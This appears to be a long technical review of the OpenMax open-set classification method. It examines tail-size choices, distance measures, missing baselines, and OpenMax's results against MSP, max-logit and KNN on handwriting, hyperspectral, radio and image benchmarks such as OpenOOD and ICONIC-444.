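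It's a little surprising that the F-measure fell at all over such a small range. Only about 4% of that class's training images lie inside a tail of 50. If new images of known classes lay at the same distances as training images, a larger tail should have caused very few of them to be rejected. Most likely, they lie farther out, a difference that the distance multiplier in later code is supposed to correct for. The weights of the lower-ranked classes, which also feed the "unknown" logit, may have contributed to the drop.

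The best tail size also depends on the ratio of known images to images that should be rejected. With 5,000 images to reject instead of 30,000, each known image wrongly rejected would offset a larger share of the possible gains, and the F-measure would probably peak at a smaller tail size. Geng and colleagues argue more generally that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose the tail size. In this experiment, it was chosen by trying different values and comparing the F-measure.

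### Revised ranks and distance measures

Bendale and Boult found the best results with α = 10. Smaller values lowered the F-measure, and larger ones brought almost no further gain. Their plots compare only α = 5 and α = 10, and they describe the result for larger values without plotting it.

The distance measure mattered little. The Euclidean-cosine mix did best, pure Euclidean distance came very close, and pure cosine distance was marginally worse than the mix. The mix reached 0.595 and the plot axes for the two single distances stop at 0.59, so the differences are probably around 0.01.

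The difference in scores is small, but Bendale and Boult have a theoretical objection to cosine distance. For example, a class mean of (10, 6, 1) and an input with logits of (100, 60, 10) point in exactly the same direction, so the cosine distance between them is zero, although the Euclidean distance is about 105. With cosine distance alone, the region accepted for a class could be an infinite cone that includes points far from any training image. Adding Euclidean distance limits how far the cone extends.

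The proof that OpenMax bounds the region of known labels uses the ordinary distance ‖μ − x‖, so its guarantee doesn't extend to later versions that use only cosine distance. In this experiment, losing the guarantee lowered the F-measure very little, presumably because few test images had logits that were both very large and in the right proportions.

### Fooling images and real unknown classes

Half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, which were especially hard for MSP to reject because most had been selected for high softmax probability. Nguyen and colleagues produced these with an evolutionary algorithm that mutated an image at random and kept the change whenever it raised the network's softmax probability for some class. The network was Caffe's AlexNet, with an error rate of 42.6%, so it was either the same network that Bendale and Boult tested or nearly the same.

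How well the selection worked depended on how the algorithm represented the images. When it built them from regular patterns, the median probability reached 88%. When it mutated pixels independently, which produces something like television static, the median was 22%. Bendale and Boult plotted F-measures for thresholds up to 0.45, and at any of these thresholds MSP would accept at least half of a typical collection of the patterned images.

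OpenMax had an advantage on the fooling images. The evolutionary search raised the probability of one class without making the other 999 logits resemble those of a real photograph, so the logit vector ended up far from the class mean. In Bendale and Boult's hammerhead shark example, the fooling image's probability falls from 0.98 under softmax to 0.00 under OpenMax, while a real hammerhead's goes from 0.57 to 0.58. However, the advantage depends on the attacker ignoring OpenMax. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017) found in *Adversarial Robustness* that OpenMax was as vulnerable as softmax to images built to imitate its class means.

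OpenMax had more trouble with real unknown classes than with fooling images. For an unfamiliar fish that the network mistakes for a hammerhead, it lowers the probability only modestly, from an already low 0.25 to 0.10. Both softmax and OpenMax label a subway train, which belongs to none of the 1,000 known classes, as "streetcar", and OpenMax assigns that label the higher probability, 0.64 against 0.52. Bendale and Boult write that "fooling rejection is much stronger than open set rejection" and attribute the difference to unknown classes that closely resemble known ones.

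The combined F-measure doesn't show whether OpenMax beat MSP at all on the real unknown classes. If the reported 3,450 additional correct images is a true count, it equals 23% of the number of fooling images, so OpenMax's whole lead over MSP could have come from the fooling images.

Bendale and Boult also plotted detection accuracy separately for fooling images and unknown classes, and OpenMax scored higher than MSP on both at every tail size. But those curves compare the two methods at the same probability threshold, and OpenMax moves some probability to "unknown" before the threshold applies. Bendale and Boult point out that it will therefore reject more inputs than softmax at a fixed threshold. Some of those inputs are known images. A fair comparison would set each method's threshold so that both reject the same share of known images, then compare how many unknowns each rejects. Without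 that, the evidence that OpenMax is better on real unknown classes is suggestive at best.

### Tuning and the missing baselines

Bendale and Boult's accounts of how they chose the settings don't quite agree. In the main paper, they write that the tail size of 20 came from repeated trials on a small held-out set, and that they tuned on non-test data. In the supplement, they instead justify 20 with a plot of F-measure over validation, fooling and unknown images, the same three kinds that make up the test set. They may have chosen 20 on held-out data and then confirmed it on the test images. If the test images did influence the choice, the effect on OpenMax's score was probably small, but OpenMax's lead was also small.

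Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022), in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, criticise how open-set papers use the F-measure and cite Bendale and Boult as an example. They object that researchers optimise thresholds on the test set and often report only the maximum F-measure. This applies to MSP here as well, since its score is taken at its best threshold, though Bendale and Boult did publish the full curve. Their objection to separate thresholds for each class doesn't fit the 2016 paper, which describes a single threshold. They also object that the F-measure treats a confusion between two known classes like an accepted unknown, and this does apply.

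OpenMax had more settings to tune than MSP, and the suggested tuning sample includes unknown images. But the threshold was chosen without using fooling images, which makes the strong results on them more convincing.

The larger gap is in the baselines. Bendale and Boult discuss a plain distance threshold but don't test one, whether shared across classes or set for each class, so the experiment can't separate the value of the Weibull curve from the value of measuring distance. They also don't test max-logit, which became a standard baseline only years later. It would have been informative because it could catch unknown images that lie close to a class mean but have low logits overall.

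## Later tail-size sweeps on handwriting, hyperspectral and radio data

Bendale and Boult's sweep stopped at a tail size of 50, on classes with over a thousand images each. Later researchers tried similar tail sizes on classes of very different sizes. A tail of 60 is about 1% of a class in one of their datasets and up to a fifth of a class in another, so raw tail sizes are hard to compare across datasets.

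### Handwritten digits and symbols

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced G-OpenMax, which extends OpenMax by training the classifier on artificial examples of "unknown". The examples come from a generative adversarial network, which trains an image generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator normally draws one class at a time. Ge and colleagues feed it blends of several classes, keep the images that the original classifier gets wrong, and train a new classifier with these images as an extra "unknown" class. They then fit the Weibull curves as in OpenMax.

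Ge and colleagues swept the tail size on two collections. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, and they used six of its ten classes as known. HASYv2 contains handwritten symbols, including Latin and Greek letters, and they used 60 known classes and 35 unknown ones. They measured accuracy on the unknown classes at the best probability threshold. On MNIST, accuracy kept improving up to a tail size of 60, but on HASYv2 large tails worked badly. They suspect their generator had trouble producing meaningful symbols.

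Class size is another possible explanation. With 60% of each class used for training, there are about 4,200 training images per digit but as few as 300 per symbol. On the quantile reading of tail size, a tail of 60 makes the rejection weight w reach one half at the 99.3rd percentile of distances for a digit and at the 90th for the smallest symbol classes. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the sweep measured only accuracy on unknown classes, which a stricter boundary should raise. Large tails could lower that accuracy if the "best" threshold was also chosen to limit rejection of known classes.

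Ge and colleagues also tried extremely large tails, which tend to increase rejections of known images as well as unknown ones. G-OpenMax stayed more accurate than OpenMax on known classes throughout, and they report that its overall performance held up. Perhaps tail size matters less when a network has its own output for "unknown" and no longer relies entirely on the score that the Weibull step takes from the known classes.

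Ge and colleagues found that OpenMax did better than MSP on MNIST, where MSP's F-measure fell quickly as they added unknown classes. But a network trained on the artificial unknowns, using only a probability threshold, was competitive with ordinary OpenMax. This suggests that, on these digits, better training data could provide roughly the same benefit as the Weibull step. When they repeated Bendale and Boult's ImageNet experiment on photographs, however, they saw no obvious improvement from G-OpenMax.

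### Twenty labelled pixels per class

The tail size is harder to set when a class has very few examples. *Few-Shot Hyperspectral Image Classification With Unknown Classes Using Multitask Deep Learning* (Liu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) uses hyperspectral images, which record a hundred or more wavelengths at every pixel. For each class, the study took 20 labelled pixels with their surrounding patches and flipped the patches to get 80 training examples.

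Their network classifies a patch and tries to reconstruct it. They expect patches from unknown classes to reconstruct badly, so they fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest reconstruction errors instead of to distances from a class mean. This distribution plays the same role as OpenMax's Weibull. They reject a patch when the distribution's cumulative probability at its error reaches 0.5, regardless of its logits. The method is therefore a quantile threshold on reconstruction error. If the distribution fits well, then with the default tail of 5% they reject any patch whose error is above the 97.5th percentile of the training errors.

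Liu and colleagues fitted the curve both to the pooled errors of all classes and to each class's errors separately. They measured F1 over the known classes, which falls both when the system accepts unknown pixels and when it rejects known ones.

On the Salinas image of Californian farmland, which has 16 known classes, the separate fits were safe with tails of 2 to 12, and 2 was best. Above 12, their F1 was lower than that of a classifier that never rejects anything. On the other two images, of a university campus in Pavia and of farmland at Indian Pines in Indiana, even a tail of 2 was too large. Overall accuracy, which also gives credit for correctly rejected pixels, stayed above the no-rejection baseline on Salinas up to a tail of 17.

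Tail sizes from 2 to 12 are 2.5% to 15% of the 80 examples, which is not an especially narrow range. The main problem is that the 80 examples include four versions of each labelled patch. A tail of 12 could come from three original patches and a tail of 2 from one, which is far too few to estimate the shape of an extreme-value distribution.

The pooled fit was less sensitive to the tail size, partly because each error is a smaller share of a larger pool. Salinas has 16 × 80 = 1,280 pooled errors, so adding one error to the tail changes the tail's share of the errors by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.25 in a separate fit. A tail of 12 puts the rejection boundary at the 99.5th percentile of the pooled errors, but at the 92.5th percentile in a separate fit. Pooling also has a statistical advantage, because the curve is fitted to more independent patches and one odd patch can't distort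 the boundary of a whole class.

The pooled fit gives every class the same boundary, so a known class that the network reconstructs poorly will have more of its pixels rejected as unknown. With 200 labelled pixels per class, the separate fits had the best F1 on all three images, slightly higher than the pooled fit.

With 20 labelled pixels per class and the default tails, the F1 scores were:

| Image | No rejection | MSP, threshold 0.5 | Pooled fit | Separate fits |
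|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| Salinas | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.927 | 0.924 |
| Indian Pines | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.807 |

The separate fits did worse than MSP on two of the three images, even though MSP used a fixed threshold that rejected almost nothing. On Salinas, both extreme-value versions clearly beat MSP. Liu and colleagues also varied the MSP threshold and found that F1 rose slightly before dropping sharply, so tuning would probably not have made MSP match them on Salinas. The gain on Salinas supports using reconstruction error, but it doesn't show much about whether the fitted curve helped, because Liu and colleagues didn't test a plain percentile of the same errors.

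### MetaMax and the scores of the wrong classes

In *MetaMax*, Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022) tried to get more data from each training image than OpenMax, which gets one distance per image. A classifier with K known classes also gives every image K − 1 scores for classes it doesn't belong to, and MetaMax fits its Weibull curves to the largest of these. It needs no class means or distances. At test time it leaves the top logit unchanged, lowers some of the others and assigns the amount removed to "unknown".

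The printed algorithm is inconsistent because the curve for class A describes the scores that other classes receive on images of A, but the test-time step uses it to judge A's own score.

Lyu and colleagues varied their tail setting from 2 to 30 on CIFAR-10. F1 stayed between 0.7109 and 0.7114, and AUROC between 93.87% and 93.88%. They call the results very robust, which is true over this range, but the range is tiny. With six known classes and 5,000 training images in each, about 25,000 wrong-class scores are available for every curve, so even a tail of 30 uses only 0.12% of them.

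Two points worked as well as thirty, which is also a little suspicious. Two points can hardly determine the shape of a curve, so the shape probably contributes little here. Perhaps few test images reach the region the curve describes.

In their comparison, MetaMax beat OpenMax and OpenMax beat softmax on all four datasets with all three network designs. On CIFAR-10 with the DenseNet design, the F1 scores were 0.711 for MetaMax, 0.669 for OpenMax and 0.547 for softmax. Across all twelve combinations, OpenMax scored 0.07 to 0.14 higher than softmax, and MetaMax scored 0.02 to 0.07 higher than OpenMax.

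Lyu and colleagues do not describe tuning OpenMax's tail size or choosing a threshold for softmax. Softmax may not have had a rejection rule at all. They report in their appendix that its ROC curve for the unknown class lies on the line for random guessing, as it would if every input got the same score. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability normally does better than that, especially on an easy dataset like MNIST.

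Lyu and colleagues report an MNIST score of 0.644 for softmax with DenseNet, which is also close to what a classifier would score if it rejected nothing. Suppose such a classifier labels all six known digits correctly and spreads the four unknown digits evenly over the known classes. Each known class then has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75. "Unknown" has an F1 of 0, so the average over the seven classes is 0.643.

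The same calculation does not explain the Tiny ImageNet result. With 20 known and 180 unknown classes, it gives about 0.17, far below the reported 0.512, so the test mix or the averaging may have been different there. Still, the large lead over softmax is not good evidence against a tuned MSP threshold. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, but their AUROC table includes neither plain OpenMax nor MSP.

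### Identifying radio transmitters

Manufacturing imperfections make radio devices of the same model differ slightly, and a neural network can learn to identify individual devices or models from their signals. Unknown classes matter in practice because an intruder's device won't be in the training data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices*, tested tail sizes from 10 to 60 on voice signals from six devices, one of them unknown. As the tail size increased, accuracy on the known devices fell from 94.74% to 93.89%, while accuracy on the unknown device didn't change.

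The distance measure mattered far more. With three unknown devices, a mix of Euclidean and cosine distance identified 93.35% of unknown signals correctly, compared with 89.21% for Euclidean distance alone and 44.36% for cosine distance alone. Accuracy on known devices was about 93.5% with all three. Bendale and Boult had found only small differences between the same measures. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues measure distances at an earlier layer, after a step that sets negative values to zero.

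They also ran the baseline that was missing in 2016, a plain distance threshold. They tried values from 1.0 to 4.5 and reported the best overall accuracy:

| Unknown devices | Best distance threshold | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.27% | 94.24% |
| 2 | 79.99% | 94.85% |
| 3 | 64.18% | 93.43% |

This is a strong result for OpenMax, especially because the threshold it was compared with was chosen with hindsight. But that threshold was the same for all devices, so the experiment supports giving each class its own scale. It doesn't show whether a percentile threshold for each device would have done as well as a Weibull.

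More recent radio papers choose the tail size by trying a few values. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* does this on validation data but doesn't report the chosen value. The validation data must include real or generated samples that stand in for unknown drones.

The drone study also tested G-OpenMax on 20 known and 5 unknown classes of signal. G-OpenMax identified 93.1% of unknown signals, slightly fewer than plain OpenMax at 93.8%. A version that left the feature layers unchanged when it added the generated examples identified 96.1%. Accuracy on known signals was about 95% for all three. The study's explanation is that retraining the whole network makes the generated examples less like real unknown signals, so they are no longer useful substitutes. The study did not compare these methods with KNN or MSP.

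Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification with Feature Fusion and Vision Transformer*, compare OpenMax with KNN. They used ten authorised and five rogue devices that communicate by LoRa, a long-range radio standard for sensors and similar equipment. For OpenMax, they tried combinations such as a tail of 20 or 40 with one, two or three revised ranks (α), and chose a tail of 40 and α = 1. For KNN, they chose 15 neighbours, also partly by trial. Each device had 1,000 training packets before augmentation, so tails of 20 and 40 are 2% and 4% of a class.

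Their OpenMax formula keeps the factor (α − i)/α from the misprinted 2016 line, so the Weibull would have no effect at their setting of α = 1. Ge and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the drone study all reprint that backwards line in full. Accuracies near 95% on known classes would be hard to reach with it, so the radio studies' code presumably differs from their published equations.

The table below shows the average of the AUROC values that Ma and colleagues report for the five rogue devices. A higher signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), means a cleaner signal.

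| Test signals | KNN | OpenMax | Devices on which KNN was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, 10 dB | 46% | 63% | 1 of 5 |
| Added noise, 20 dB | 73% | 72% | 2 of 5 |
| Added noise, 30 dB | 88% | 83% | 5 of 5 |
| Added noise, 40 dB | 93% | 87% | 5 of 5 |
| Real location, 10–20 dB | 53% | 64% | 2 of 5 |
| Real location, 20–30 dB | 77% | 75% | 2 of 5 |
| Real location, 30–40 dB | 85% | 82% | 3 of 5 |
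| Real location, over 40 dB | 98% | 85% | 5 of 5 |

KNN won 25 of the 40 comparisons, including all those with the cleanest signals. OpenMax was better in heavy noise, where KNN sometimes did worse than guessing. At the noisiest location, KNN's AUROC for one rogue device was 26%, which means the rogue's packets usually lay closer to the training data than those of authorised devices. OpenMax reached 83% on the same device, possibly because it uses the logits as well as a distance. Ma and colleagues didn't test MSP or max-logit on the same trained network, so the logits alone might have done just as well.

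OpenMax also needs less storage and time than KNN. KNN had to store 78.2 MB of training features and took 0.64 milliseconds per packet, compared with 0.16 MB and 0.40 milliseconds for OpenMax. On a small receiver, the difference in storage could matter more than a few points of AUROC.

### The same tails as shares of a class

Dividing tail size by the number of training examples makes the settings easier to compare. The figure for Wang and colleagues assumes that all 7,000 of their recordings are voice signals, split evenly across six devices, and that half were used for training. The last column gives pytorch-ood's default tail size of 25 as a share of the training examples.

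| Data | Examples per class | Tail size | Share of class | Share at a tail of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 4,200 | improves up to 60 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| HASYv2, smallest classes | 300 | 60, for comparison | 20% | 8% |
| Salinas, separate fits | 80 | safe from 2 to 12 | 2.5–15% | 31% |
| Voice signals | about 580 | 10 to 60, nearly flat | 1.7–10% | 4% |
| LoRa | 1,000 | 40 chosen over 20 | 4% | 2.5% |

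The studies agree better when tail size is expressed as a percentage of class size. A tail of 60, which suits digits but fails on symbols, is a different percentage in each case, and a limit of 12 does not look unusually strict. Several of the preferred values fall between about 1% and 4% of a class, including the 2016 sweep's peak at roughly 1.6%.

That is still not a universal rule. A tail size of 2.5% was already too large on Pavia and Indian Pines, while about 10% caused little loss on the voice signals. The studies also measured different things. Ge and colleagues scored only the unknown classes, which favours large tails, whereas Liu and colleagues scored the known classes, which favours small ones.

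A fixed default tail size is hard to justify, because a tail of 25 puts the halfway point of w at about the 99.7th percentile for an MNIST digit but at the 84th for a class of 80 examples. In the few-shot case, a tail of 25 is also twice the limit that Liu and colleagues found on Salinas, although their limit is for reconstruction errors and applies only roughly to OpenMax. Their default, 5% of the training examples, at least scales with the size of the dataset.

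The papers also differ in how much the test data influenced their preferred tail sizes. Ge and colleagues chose tail sizes from the sweep on unknown classes and then compared methods on those same classes, which probably inflates the results of OpenMax and G-OpenMax relative to MSP. Liu and colleagues set their 5% rule separately and note that it isn't optimal, so the sweep didn't improve their main results. Wang and colleagues varied the tail size on test signals, but their curve-fitting example uses the customary 20. Ma and colleagues mention no separate rogue devices for choosing between 20 and 40 or for setting the number of neighbours in KNN, so the five test devices may have influenced both choices.

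## Standard benchmarks: OpenOOD and ICONIC-444

The studies of handwriting and radio signals compared OpenMax with other methods on different networks, and several chose tail sizes or thresholds using the test classes. OpenOOD is a shared codebase meant to remove such differences. It tests every method that works on an already trained classifier with the same classifier and the same images, so any difference between two methods' results comes from the methods or their settings.

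The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes 35 methods and nine benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks each split one dataset into known and unknown classes, as open-set papers usually do. Another four use a whole dataset as the known classes and take the unknown images from other datasets, a setup called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. OpenMax and the simple thresholds run on both kinds of benchmark without changes.

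The first version of OpenOOD used one training run per method, and some of its extra training images came from the same classes as the unknown test images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) separated the two sets of classes, used three training runs on all but the largest dataset, and put more emphasis on ImageNet.

### One network and one version of OpenMax

OpenOOD version 1.5 has four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes), and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, for ImageNet-1K and trained the smaller ResNet-18 for the other three.

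Near and far OOD are defined somewhat differently for CIFAR and ImageNet. For the CIFAR classifiers, the near images come from the other CIFAR dataset and from Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects. The far images are digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which other labels are close to them, so they grouped the unknown datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. A "far" dataset for ImageNet is therefore little more than one that existing detectors found easy. Two of the three far datasets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, were in the near group in 2022.

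Zhang and colleagues' results table doesn't list OpenMax's tail size or number of revised ranks, or show whether the score is the "unknown" probability or the highest known-class probability. OpenOOD can search for settings by trying several values on validation data that include some unknown images and keeping those with the best AUROC. This search is off by default, according to GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a copy of the project's documentation from June 2026, so the OpenMax results most likely describe a single untuned configuration. The installation instructions also call for libMR, so the Weibull fits are probably of the original kind.

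Even with a fixed tail size, OpenMax would behave differently on each dataset, because the same number of tail images is a larger share of a smaller class. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, so OpenMax would be about ten times as strict there, measured by the share of training images beyond the halfway point of w. A poor score in this benchmark is therefore evidence against one version of OpenMax, and a different tail size might improve the score.

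Zhang and colleagues also list the classifier's accuracy on known images. OpenMax and MSP have the same accuracy on all four datasets, for instance 77.25% on CIFAR-100. Since OpenMax can change labels, these are almost certainly the network's accuracies before OpenMax revises the logits. They would not show any cases where OpenMax changed a correct label to a wrong one.

AUROC also ignores whether the network labels known images correctly, which probably hurts MSP. On ImageNet-1K the network mislabels about 24% of known images. It often has low confidence when it is wrong, so MSP tends to give these images low scores. Those low scores lower MSP's AUROC, although in practice it's usually better to reject a mistake than to accept it.

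### Near and far OOD on four datasets

The table gives AUROC in percent. The two figures with an asterisk come from Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), who reran the benchmark in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*.

| Known classes | Unknown images | OpenMax | MSP | Max-logit | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 90.6 |
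| CIFAR-10 | far | 89.6 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 76.4 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 80.3* |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 79.5 | 77.8 | 79.6* | 82.4 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 80.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.2 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
| ImageNet-1K | near | 74.8 | 76.0 | 76.5 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | far | 89.3 | 85.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 |

On near OOD, OpenMax trails MSP on every dataset, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. On far OOD, it is 1.1 points behind on CIFAR-10, level on ImageNet-200, 1.7 points ahead on CIFAR-100 and 4.0 points ahead on ImageNet-1K.

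On ImageNet-1K, OpenMax fits a thousand Weibull curves and beats MSP by four points, but max-logit gains slightly more without fitting anything. Max-logit matches or beats OpenMax in seven of the eight rows and trails by 0.1 points in the other. Perhaps the far images tend to produce low logits for every class, which max-logit and OpenMax can use to reject them but MSP can't. If so, most of OpenMax's lead over MSP on these images has little to do with the Weibull.

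The choice of score may partly explain the losses on near OOD. A near unknown image often resembles two known classes at once, and the "unknown" probability, if OpenOOD uses it, largely does not reflect uncertainty between them.

KNN beats OpenMax in seven of the eight rows, all except near OOD on ImageNet-1K. On near OOD, KNN is 2.6 points ahead of MSP with 10 known classes, level with 100, 1.8 points behind with 200 and 4.9 points behind with ImageNet-1K's 1,000. On far OOD, it stays ahead of MSP throughout. Distance to the training data seems to become less useful for near OOD as the number of known classes grows, though the networks and the unknown images also change.

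OpenOOD also includes MDS, which is close to the plain distance threshold that Bendale and Boult left out. MDS rejects an input by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean, a distance that accounts for how the features vary together. On ImageNet-1K, MDS reaches 55.4% on near OOD and 74.3% on far OOD, 19 and 15 points below OpenMax. MDS is also far behind on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and the two methods are roughly level only on far OOD for CIFAR-10.

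This result favors OpenMax but doesn't show that the Weibull is responsible. MDS ignores the logits and applies one threshold to all classes, and either difference could explain the gap. Changing the distance improves MDS a great deal without any Weibull. The variant RMDS, which subtracts the input's distance to the training data as a whole, beats OpenMax on near OOD on all four datasets, with 77.0% on ImageNet-1K. On far OOD, RMDS scores higher than OpenMax on both CIFAR datasets and two to three points lower on both ImageNet datasets.

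As of June 2026, GitPedia lists more than 60 supported methods, but version 1.5 is still the latest release. All four methods in the table score noticeably below the best results on ImageNet-1K. ASH, which prunes and rescales the network's activations, reached 78.2% on near OOD and 95.7% on far OOD in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10 it did much worse than all four, with 75.3% and 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method performs best in every case.

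### Which gaps exceed the sampling error

Novello and colleagues examined how much these AUROC values might overstate a method's performance because the test set is finite. AUROC depends on the share of known images that a method rejects at each threshold, which the CIFAR benchmarks estimate from 9,000 images. By chance, those images may be a little easier than known images in general.

Their correction comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods with finite-sample guarantees. It raises each estimated rejection rate so that, with at least 99% probability, the true rates are at or below the corrected ones at every threshold. They then recompute AUROC from the corrected rates. The resulting estimate is cautious, but not necessarily more accurate.

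Comparing the gap between OpenMax and MSP with the size of each method's correction roughly shows which differences to take seriously. All figures are AUROC points from Novello and colleagues' rerun, which left out ImageNet-1K.

| Known classes | Unknown images | OpenMax minus MSP | Correction for OpenMax | Correction for MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | −0.48 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | −1.47 | 1.23 | 1.02 |
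| CIFAR-100 | near | −3.76 | 1.71 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | +1.54 | 1.60 | 1.58 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | −2.90 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | +0.21 | 1.64 | 1.37 |

Only three gaps exceed both corrections, and all three favour MSP. OpenMax's lead on far OOD for CIFAR-100 falls just short of doing so, though it exceeds the corrections of about 1.3 points at 95% confidence. Its tiny lead on far OOD for ImageNet-200 reverses after correction, with MSP ahead by 88.83% to 88.77%.

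This criterion is too strict for comparing two methods. Both methods score the same known images, so an unusually easy set helps both, and much of the error cancels when we take the difference between their results. Novello and colleagues correct each method separately and don't test differences. The training runs in version 1.5 also suggest that the CIFAR-100 lead is real, because OpenMax was 1.7 points ahead and the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.4 points for each method. By the same standard, the 0.4-point deficit on near OOD for CIFAR-10 could easily be noise.

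On ImageNet-1K, the known test set has 45,000 images, five times as many as for CIFAR. The same correction should therefore be a little under half as large, or roughly 0.5 to 0.8 points. OpenMax's gaps on ImageNet-1K, a 1.3-point loss on near OOD and a 4.0-point gain on far OOD, would both exceed it.

None of this covers the choice of unknown datasets, which is probably the larger uncertainty. The near group contains two datasets and the far group three or four, so replacing one could plausibly move a group's average by more than a point.

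Novello and colleagues' rerun also contains some of the better evidence for OpenMax. Besides AUROC, they report the share of known images a method rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown ones. FPR95, as defined earlier, instead fixes the share of known images accepted. On near OOD for CIFAR-10, OpenMax rejects 46.8% of known images, MSP 53.6% and max-logit 67.5%, even though the three have almost the same AUROC.

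OpenMax beats both MSP and max-logit by this measure in four of the six comparisons: near and far OOD on CIFAR-10, and far OOD on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. It does clearly worse than both on near OOD for ImageNet-200, where it rejects 63.3% of known images and MSP rejects 55.3%. The finite-sample corrections are between about two and three points, so the large gaps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 are unlikely to be due to which known images happened to be in the test set. KNN does better than OpenMax in five of the six comparisons.

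Someone who must catch nearly every unknown image and can tolerate rejecting many known ones might therefore choose OpenMax over MSP on CIFAR-10, even though OpenMax has a lower AUROC.

### ICONIC-444: a much better result for OpenMax

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 22 methods from OpenOOD on images very different from OpenOOD's own. Its dataset contains 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly food, in 444 classes. A prototype industrial sorting machine took the photographs as the objects fell past its camera, and each image shows one object on a plain blue background.

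Krumpl and colleagues defined four classification tasks: 7 classes of almonds, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels ("Kernels"), and 324 classes of undamaged food ("Food-grade"). For each task, near OOD means other food and far OOD means non-food objects such as glass and stones. "Extreme" images come from ImageNet and three other public datasets, and "synthetic" images imitate faults such as noise or a blank frame. They trained a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer three times each on every task, and the classifiers reached 93% to 96% accuracy on test images from known classes.

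These are the average AUROC values in percent:

| Unknown images | OpenMax | MSP | Max-logit | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 86.5 | 79.9 | 78.3 | 84.3 |
| Far | 90.5 | 85.9 | 85.1 | 92.5 |
| Extreme | 95.2 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 96.3 |
| Synthetic | 93.2 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 94.0 |
| Average | 91.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 | 91.8 |

OpenMax beats MSP by 10 points on average and max-logit by 16. On near OOD, where it was weak in OpenOOD, only GRAM does better among the other 21 methods. GRAM compares correlations between activations throughout the network and has the highest average AUROC, 95.5%.

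The overall average gives half its weight to the extreme and synthetic images, where max-logit does especially badly. Averaged over only near and far OOD, OpenMax scores 88.5%, KNN 88.4%, MSP 82.9% and max-logit 81.7%. This reduces OpenMax's lead over max-logit from 16 points to 7, which is still larger than its lead over MSP or max-logit anywhere in OpenOOD.

For each type of unknown image, Krumpl and colleagues give a ± value that is the standard deviation over all seeds, networks and tasks. In OpenMax's near-OOD result of 86.5 ± 4.2, the 4.2 therefore mostly reflects differences between tasks such as almonds and wheat, and is not a margin of error for the mean. The ± value beside the overall average is calculated differently. For OpenMax it is 3.76, exactly the standard deviation of its four category means, so it shows how much those means vary between categories.

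The spread matters to anyone choosing a method for a single task. On extreme images, the standard deviation is 31 points for max-logit, 20 for MSP and 6 for OpenMax, so max-logit must have done well in some combinations of task and network and very badly in others. Krumpl and colleagues also found that the number of unknown images OpenMax and KNN accepted varied substantially with the type of network. They generally accepted fewer on ResNet-18 than on the transformer.

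Tuning doesn't explain OpenMax's success, because OpenMax nearly matched a tuned KNN with what appears to be a fixed configuration. Krumpl and colleagues chose the number of neighbours in KNN from five values between 50 and 1,000, using a validation set that included 10,000 images from six non-food classes. They list no such search for OpenMax, and MSP and max-logit have no settings to tune.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

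Krumpl and colleagues built their experiments on the OpenOOD code, so a difference in implementation probably doesn't explain the pattern. They attribute it to the images, which have a constant background and vary little within a class. The features therefore form compact, well-separated clusters, which helps methods that measure distances or other statistics of the features. The ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them was 3.67 for the Food-grade task and 1.31 for ImageNet.

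The explanation makes sense for KNN and probably for OpenMax too. An unusual distance from a class mean is more informative when the class is a tight cluster. But the cluster comparison used a ResNet-18 for the food images and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, so some of the difference may come from the network. Krumpl and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis.

The number of classes may also matter. The advantage of KNN and similar methods shrank from the 7-class almond task to the 324-class food task, where they performed worse than methods such as ASH that modify the activations. In OpenOOD, KNN's relative performance on near OOD also declined as the number of classes grew. Three of the four ICONIC-444 tasks have fewer than 30 classes, so the averages mostly reflect classifiers with few known classes.

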